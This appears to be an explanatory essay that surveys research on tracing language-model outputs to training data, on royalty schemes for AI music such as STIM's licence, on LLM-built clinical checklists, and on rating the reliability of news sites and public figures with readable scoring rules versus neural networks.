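*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment to compare simple methods with ones that need more computing power. The researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text. For each of 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in, they used three methods to pick the ten most important passages. The methods were BM25, a vector method called Gecko, and their own gradient method, TrackStar.

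They first checked whether any of the ten passages stated the fact. Then they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | Facts stated in at least one of the ten passages | Average rise in probability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

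The simple methods were much better than the gradient method at finding passages that state the fact, but much worse at finding passages that change the model. Better searching would not help them catch up on the second task. In a smaller collection where Chang and colleagues already knew which sentences stated each fact, training on those sentences raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the ones TrackStar chose.

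A passage that doesn't state an answer can still help a model guess it. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, and may have taught the model to link the name with Ethiopia. Some other choices were plainly noise. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics.

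BM25 suits an encyclopedia publisher that wants credit for a fact it published, while TrackStar suits a company that wants to know what made its model answer correctly. These are different questions, but their answers became more alike as models grew and trained for longer.

The second measurement somewhat favours TrackStar, because gradients describe the effect of this kind of small training step. It also starts from the finished model, so a passage from which the model learned a fact early on may now have little effect, even though the model would never have learned the fact without that passage or another like it. Chang and colleagues used the extra step because retraining such a large model was too expensive.

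### Results from 2025 and 2026

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by teaching a language model invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents they wrote, so the documents that state a fact are also the ones that caused the model's answer about it.

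BM25 found all of these documents. TRAK found 88% when one document taught each fact but only 7% when fifty did. When the team added irrelevant documents phrased like the questions, BM25 still found 96% on average and TRAK found almost none. BM25 took seconds to search 500 documents on an ordinary processor, while EK-FAC, a close approximation of influence functions, took about three hours on a specialised chip.

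Much of the gradient methods' failure had a fixable cause. The usual gradient for a word shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. A word the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore gets one-hundredth of the weight it would have without this factor, even if it is the answer. The methods then average over the whole document, so the few words that matter have little effect on the score. When Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring words, EK-FAC's share of correct documents rose from 59% to 100%, and from 6% to 100% with the misleading documents added. On a harder task with invented sorting rules, it reached only 55%, while BM25 again found every correct document.

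BM25 had an advantage in both tasks because the questions shared unusual words with the right documents. When *DATE-LM* (2025) altered the facts in a way that broke this overlap, gradient methods consistently beat BM25. The work of a musician whose style shaped a song, or of a writer whose argument a chatbot has paraphrased, may share few exact phrases with the output.

In music, Deng and colleagues found that similarity and influence tend to agree on the few most influential pieces but match poorly overall. Similarity may therefore identify a near-copy but still be a bad way to divide royalties among everyone else.

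Gradient scores have a different problem, because some pieces score highly for almost every output. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) split each score into three parts. If a piece scores 3 on average over all outputs, 4 over a group of related outputs and 6 for one song, 3 points are global, 1 belongs to the group and 2 are specific to that song. In one music model, the global part made up 40% of the variation in scores from the simplest gradient method, but only 4% of the variation in scores from TRAK.

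The team then retrained the models without the clips that scored highest on each part. This made the corresponding outputs less likely than removing the same number of random clips did, so the global part reflects a real effect. A royalty scheme would have to decide whether to pay for a clip with a high global score every time the model generates a song, or only once for helping to train the model. The groups also matched genres only weakly, so a folk singer could not read her group score as credit for folk music.

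### Two identical songs

Suppose songs A and B are identical but have different owners. A model can produce a certain hit if its training data include either song, but not if both are missing.

| Method | Credit for A | Credit for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the hit | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| Effect of removing the song | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley value | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Both songs match the hit perfectly, so scoring by similarity gives each full credit. Removing either song changes nothing because the other remains, so scoring by removal gives neither any credit. The Shapley value averages a song's contribution over every order in which the songs could join the training data. The song that comes first gets all the credit for that order, and each song comes first in half the orders, so each gets half the credit.

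Even retraining on random subsets does not give a single answer, because the measured contribution depends on the subset size. Suppose A makes a difference only when B is missing. If each subset contains a random half of the data, B is missing half the time, so A's average effect is 50% of its full effect. If each subset contains 90% of the data, the average falls to 10%. *Datamodels* (2022), which introduced this kind of retraining, notes that the most useful subset size varies from case to case.

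*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes dividing revenue by Shapley value. The shares add up to the whole, but an owner can collect more by adding copies. If B's owner adds nine, there are eleven identical songs and each gets one-eleventh, so B's owner collects 91% of the money and A's owner 9%. Giving one share to each owner instead of each song would restore the equal split, but if B's owner had copied A, A's owner could fairly claim everything. None of the three methods depends on who wrote the song first, so someone has to choose what to reward before calculating the shares.

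Exact Shapley values are also infeasible to compute for large collections. Even 22 artists can form about 4.2 million groups, and each group would need its own trained model.

### What the licences pay for

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, tested whether current scores are good enough for royalties. They retrained a music model 22 times, each time without one artist's catalogue, and compared the real effects on 200 generated pieces with the estimates of two gradient methods. Under their economic model, the best royalty rate is

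rate = informativeness / risk aversion, limited to between 0 and 1.

Informativeness is 1 if the scores track an artist's true contribution perfectly and 0 if they are pure noise. Risk aversion measures how strongly the artist prefers a steady income. If informativeness is 0.05 and risk aversion is 2, her royalty should be 2.5% of the revenue attributed to her, and the rest of her pay should be a fixed fee.

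At most one of the 22 artists had scores accurate enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee. The two methods ranked effects about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. Dividing a fixed sum in proportion to the scores would cancel a scale difference that was the same for everyone, but it would not help the several artists whose contribution was positive under one method and negative under the other.

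Some companies record which tracks go into the system when it generates a song, so they don't have to estimate influence. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) examined such records from a generator called MixAudio. The recorded tracks shaped the music as intended, and an audit rarely found copies of training tracks that were missing from the records. A musician could easily check whether her song was on the list. But the list leaves out songs used only to train the model, and the study recommends human review of any important decision based on the list.

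When AI companies license music at all, they mostly pay flat fees for a whole catalogue or genre, and they rarely disclose what they trained on, according to Zhang and colleagues. STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for about 100,000 songwriters and other rights holders, tried a more ambitious approach in September 2025, when it licensed its first AI company, the start-up Songfox (Desmarais, 2025). The first phase was a pilot with "only a limited number of works", according to RouteNote, a music distributor.

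The licence combines a simple method with a costly one. STIM divides the money for training equally among all the works in the licence. For AI-generated songs, it wants to pay according to each work's influence. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* describes measurement by a neutral outside company as mandatory, and Sureel is the preferred company. Where attribution is not reliable enough, STIM will instead pay according to how the AI service used the works in training.

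STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and initially requires monthly analyses from licensees, partly to evaluate the technology. A songwriter who knows the total paid for training and the number of works can check her equal share by dividing the total by the number of works. She can't check her share of the generated songs, because STIM's public explanation gives neither a formula for influence nor an error rate.

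## Can a neural network do the reading and a simple rule do the scoring?

A neural network can help produce a score that people can check. If the network only proposes the scoring rule, people can read everything used to calculate the score. If it must also read every article or essay, people can check how the points are added up but must test the network's reading separately.

### Checklists written by language models

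*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (January 2026) presents AgentScore, a system in which language models write medical checklists. The checklist below predicts which intensive-care patients will need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A patient with two or more points counts as high risk.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient has a breathing tube or is on a ventilator | 1 |
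| Heart rate divided by mean blood pressure is at least 1.5 | 1 |
| Blood urea nitrogen is at least 25 mg/dL | 1 |
| White blood cell count is in the top quarter | 1 |

A nurse can divide a heart rate of 120 by a mean blood pressure of 75, get 1.6 and award the point. FasterRisk and RiskSLIM would not have found this ratio on their own, because they choose among inputs that an analyst has already prepared. AgentScore can combine measurements, but by the paper's rough estimate, 50 measurements allow 7.6 trillion possible items. Testing them all at a tenth of a second each would take 24,000 years, so AgentScore uses a language model to propose items that make medical sense.

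The language model is given the names of the measurements and summary statistics, but no patient's record, and suggests items for the score. An ordinary program tests each item on past patients. It rejects any item whose AUC is below 0.60 on its own, and most items that pick out nearly the same patients as an earlier one. A second language-model agent removes items that make no clinical sense. A third assembles up to six items and revises its choice using the program's test results on how well each version predicts. The program then sets the cutoff score, and the hospital no longer needs the language models.

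The researchers compared methods on eight tasks using American hospital records, such as predicting which heart failure patients would die in hospital.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Decision tree, four questions deep | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists, which uses no language model | 0.62 |
| Language model without the tests on patient data | 0.59 |

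The last row shows how much the tests on patient data contribute. AgentScore's lead over FasterRisk and RiskSLIM is less convincing, because the researchers allowed those methods only weights of −1, 0 and 1. They also did not test a black-box model, so a hospital can't tell from these results how much accuracy it would give up by using a checklist.

AgentScore did not always keep its advantage in new places either. When predicting deaths in intensive care at a second hospital, it had an AUC of 0.738, compared with 0.759 for Optimal Checklists. For deaths among Canadians with cystic fibrosis, AgentScore's AUC was only 0.601, but Optimal Checklists did worse than guessing, at 0.454.

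Nobody can find out exactly why the language model suggested these items, but people don't need to know that to add up a patient's points or test the checklist on new patients. They can also spot oddities. For example, AgentScore's checklist for heart failure gives a point for creatinine between 1.5 and 5.0. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so a patient whose level rises from 4.9 to 5.1 loses a point despite getting sicker. There may be a statistical reason for the upper limit, and any doctor who reads the checklist can ask what it is.

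The clinicians in the study seemed to care more about whether a score had been tested than about who had written it. On average, the 18 clinicians rated their trust in an AI-generated score at 2.7 out of 5, and at 4.4 if it had passed an outside test on 50,000 patients.

### Letting a network answer the questions

AgentScore is no longer needed once it has written the checklist, because hospitals already record heart rates and blood tests as numbers. There is no such record of whether an article's sources support its claims, so a person or a model has to read each article. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network does the reading and judges a few named items, and a simple formula calculates the score from those judgements alone. Developers train the network on examples in which people have labelled every item. With a language model, they can write the items as questions instead, much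 as the Estonian researchers gave their models nine criteria for marking essays.

Suppose a website labels an article "reliable" if it scores at least 70 points on this public checklist, and the network gets one answer wrong.

| Item | Points for "yes" | Correct answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article names a source for each main claim | 30 | yes | yes |
| The sources support those claims | 30 | yes | no |
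| The headline matches the text | 15 | no | no |
| The outlet publishes corrections | 15 | yes | yes |
| The article separates news from opinion | 10 | yes | yes |
| **Total** | **100** | **85** | **55** |

The publisher can see that the second answer took 30 points off the article's score and point to the passage in the source that supports the claim. Once the website corrects that answer, anyone can work out that the article should have 85 points. If a network had given only the final score of 55, the publisher would have had to guess what to dispute. Readers can also argue about the weights, for example whether a misleading headline should take off more than 15 points.

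The public can't see how the network reached its answers. It may have misread the source, or it may have answered "no" because it had learned to associate the outlet with false stories. Correcting one article's answers doesn't show how many other articles have the same mistake. If the network gets each answer right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five right for 0.95⁵, or 77%, of articles, and at least one wrong for nearly one article in four.

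Some of those errors won't matter. A mistake on the ten-point item would have left this article at 75, still above the pass mark. But a wrong label can do harm. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues found in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* that people can believe true news less after a language model wrongly labels it false. The website could measure the error rate by having people answer the same five questions for a random sample of articles. They would probably agree more often about whether a headline matches the text than about whether an article deserves 55 points.

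Reading and scoring can also become mixed inside the model. Many concept bottleneck models pass on a probability, such as 0.62, instead of a "yes" or "no". If developers train the network and the formula together, the decimals can contain other information that helps predict the outcome. The item "the headline matches the text" would then partly measure something else. Rounding every answer to "yes" or "no" removes most of this hidden information, though it may reduce accuracy.

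### Ratings of news sites

NewsGuard and Media Bias Fact Check employ people to rate news sites by written criteria, which is slow and expensive. Loru, Nudo and colleagues tested in *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025) whether language models would give similar ratings. They showed three models the homepages of 2,302 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable".

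The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considered unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini called 33% of those unreliable. NewsGuard also looks at things like correction policies, which a homepage may not show.

The models did almost as well without the homepages. When they were given only the web address, GPT-4o mini's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 to 0.77, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 0.85 to 0.78. The models had probably learned the sites' reputations in training. The five-item checklist would have the same problem, because a network could answer every question from the outlet's reputation. A new outlet has no reputation to use, and an outlet that has improved may still be scored on its old one.

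*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), the published version of the study, covers six models and likewise suggests that they may rely on word associations instead of criteria. Asking a model for its criteria may not show whether it applies them, since models can match people's answers for quite different reasons, as researchers write in Scientific American. The models in the 2025 comparison are old, and newer ones may read more carefully. A developer can test a model by removing the outlet's name from an article and seeing whether the answers change.

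Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, also combine a formula with a network, but they use the formula first. It produces the scores from which the network learns:

source score = 0.4 × Media Bias Fact Check + 0.35 × Ad Fontes Media + 0.25 × NewsGuard

article score = source score × share of information left intact

Most of the original articles had high scores, so the team damaged some to create low-scoring examples. Altering or deleting an article's numbers halves its score, and misspelling common words multiplies it by 0.85. Every BBC article starts at 0.9, so one with altered numbers gets 0.45 and one with misspellings gets about 0.77. After training on more than 140,000 examples, the network gives any text a score from 0.1 to 1.

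On sources it had not seen in training, the network predicted the formula's scores with an R² of 0.78. The best readable rule, based on how many names and numbers a text contains and how easy it is to read, reached only 0.04. Counting surface features fails for news as it does for essays. But the network's result is weak evidence that its score measures reliability. The formula gives an undamaged BBC article 0.9 even if the story is wrong, and a network can learn to recognise misspellings without checking any facts. Tests on four outside collections of claims are more informative. The team reduced the network's scores to "reliable" or "unreliable", and 71% to 82% of the results were correct.

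TRACE also gives reasons for each score, but a separate language model writes them after receiving the score. When the researchers changed the score, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, the written reasons supported the new number in 89% of cases. Chandra and colleagues take this as a sign that scores and reasons agree, though they acknowledge that the reasons do not describe how the scoring network works. A publisher with a wrong score would therefore usually get reasons that support it. In a survey of 53 users with no control group, 81% said they felt more confident when they saw reasons as well as a score. The five-item checklist is safer in this respect because its answers determine the total, so correcting an answer changes the score.

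### Track records of public figures

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a browser tool that would show how reliable a public figure's past statements have been. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The tool would collect a person's statements, sample claims from them, and sort the claims into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against later events, and the promises against what the person did. Users would see a rating for each type of claim and could look up the individual verdicts.

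An average of such verdicts is easy to check, but each verdict can be hard to reach. For vague claims, Forethought suggests a weighted average over plausible interpretations. Suppose a minister predicts that unemployment will fall "soon", and it falls after nine months. If the model gives 60% of the weight to "within six months" and 40% to "within a year", the prediction scores 0.4. If it reverses the weights, the score is 0.6. Readers can look up when unemployment fell, but the choice of weights depends on the model's judgement.

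The sample also limits what a rating can show. If the tool checks 100 of the minister's factual claims and 80 hold up, the margin of error from sampling is about eight percentage points either way, so she may be no less reliable than a rival who scored 85. Checking more claims would narrow the margin. Forethought estimates that assessing one person could cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, which is affordable if many readers share the result.

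A politician could improve her rating by saying only what is obviously true, or by deleting predictions that turned out wrong. To counter this, Forethought would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. But "interesting" is harder to define than "true", so tracking it adds another judgement that people must take on trust.

For disputed topics, Forethought would either let users choose which sources to trust or mark the claims as controversial. If users choose their own sources, the minister might have a rating of 90 on one reader's screen and 60 on another's, with no single rating to contest. Forethought says early prototypes exist and expects errors to be small enough for useful ratings, but it gives no test results.

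### Passing on the hard cases

A readable rule can also settle the clear cases and leave the rest to a person or a more powerful model, as the kidney rules did. The lender with the invented scorecard might approve everyone with 80 points or more, refuse everyone below 60, and use a neural network to decide the rest.

The applicant with two late payments has 60 points, so her case would go to the network. With a single pass mark of 70, she could see that one fewer late payment would get her the loan, but with the network deciding, she can't tell what would. Applicants in the middle have the most to gain from a readable rule, because one wrong entry or one small improvement can change their result. Applicants with 20 points also need reasons, but they still get them from the scorecard.

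The simple rule may also pass people with unusual circumstances to the network more often. Suppose a lender used the kidney rules' test, so that a rule decides only when the 99% confidence interval is wholly above or below two-thirds, and 80% of past borrowers in each of two groups had repaid. With 1,000 past borrowers in the first group, the interval runs from about 77% to 83%, so the rule approves similar applicants. With only 50 in the second, it runs from about 65% to 95%, so the rule passes similar applicants to the network. Recent immigrants could be passed to the network for this reason even if they were no riskier than other borrowers.

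Loru and colleagues found that the language models they tested agreed with Media Bias Fact Check on more than 90% of the news sites it rated as having high or low credibility. But GPT-4o mini called 75% of the medium-credibility sites unreliable, compared with 66% for Llama 3.1 and about half for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If a public rule passed these sites to a language model, many of their ratings would depend on which model was used.

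*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* describes borderline scores as a prompt for doctors to use their own judgement. A doctor can tell a patient the reason for the decision, and a loan officer could give an applicant the reason in writing. If a network decides instead, the lender can at least give the applicant a counterfactual explanation.

### What would those who are rated accept?

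Forethought expects unreliable sources to attack any tool that rates them badly, and perhaps to build rival tools. It therefore considers a method that outsiders can audit "probably essential", and thinks openness would also reduce the risk of lawsuits.

Reliable outlets may have good reasons to object too. In the study by Loru and colleagues, all three models classified reliable right-leaning sites as unreliable much more often than they did reliable sites in the centre or on the left. This comparison treats NewsGuard's ratings as correct, which some outlets would dispute. But a company that uses NewsGuard as its standard could hardly defend a model that departs from those ratings more often for one political side.

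Such a bias could also distort politicians' ratings. Suppose two politicians each make 100 claims, of which 90 are true, and the model recognises all the false ones. If it wrongly rejects 10% of one politician's true claims and 2% of the other's, they score 81 and about 88. Both politicians can check the addition, but they can't detect the bias that way. As in Amsterdam, someone has to compare the error rates for each group.

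By Binns's standard, the checklist should also include only items that people of any political outlook could accept as reasons for an outlet to lose points, such as failing to correct errors. Covering a particular politician is not such a reason, yet "trump" and "biden" were among the words that the models most often listed as decisive when they labeled a site unreliable. A fixed checklist has no item for politicians' names, but the names could still affect how a network answers a question about neutral language.

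Forethought describes a test for AI systems that could detect this. In a "flip test", the tester changes only the party or organisation named in a text and checks whether the model's judgement changes. A rating company could let any outlet request this test on its own articles, and have a person answer the item whenever the two versions get different answers.
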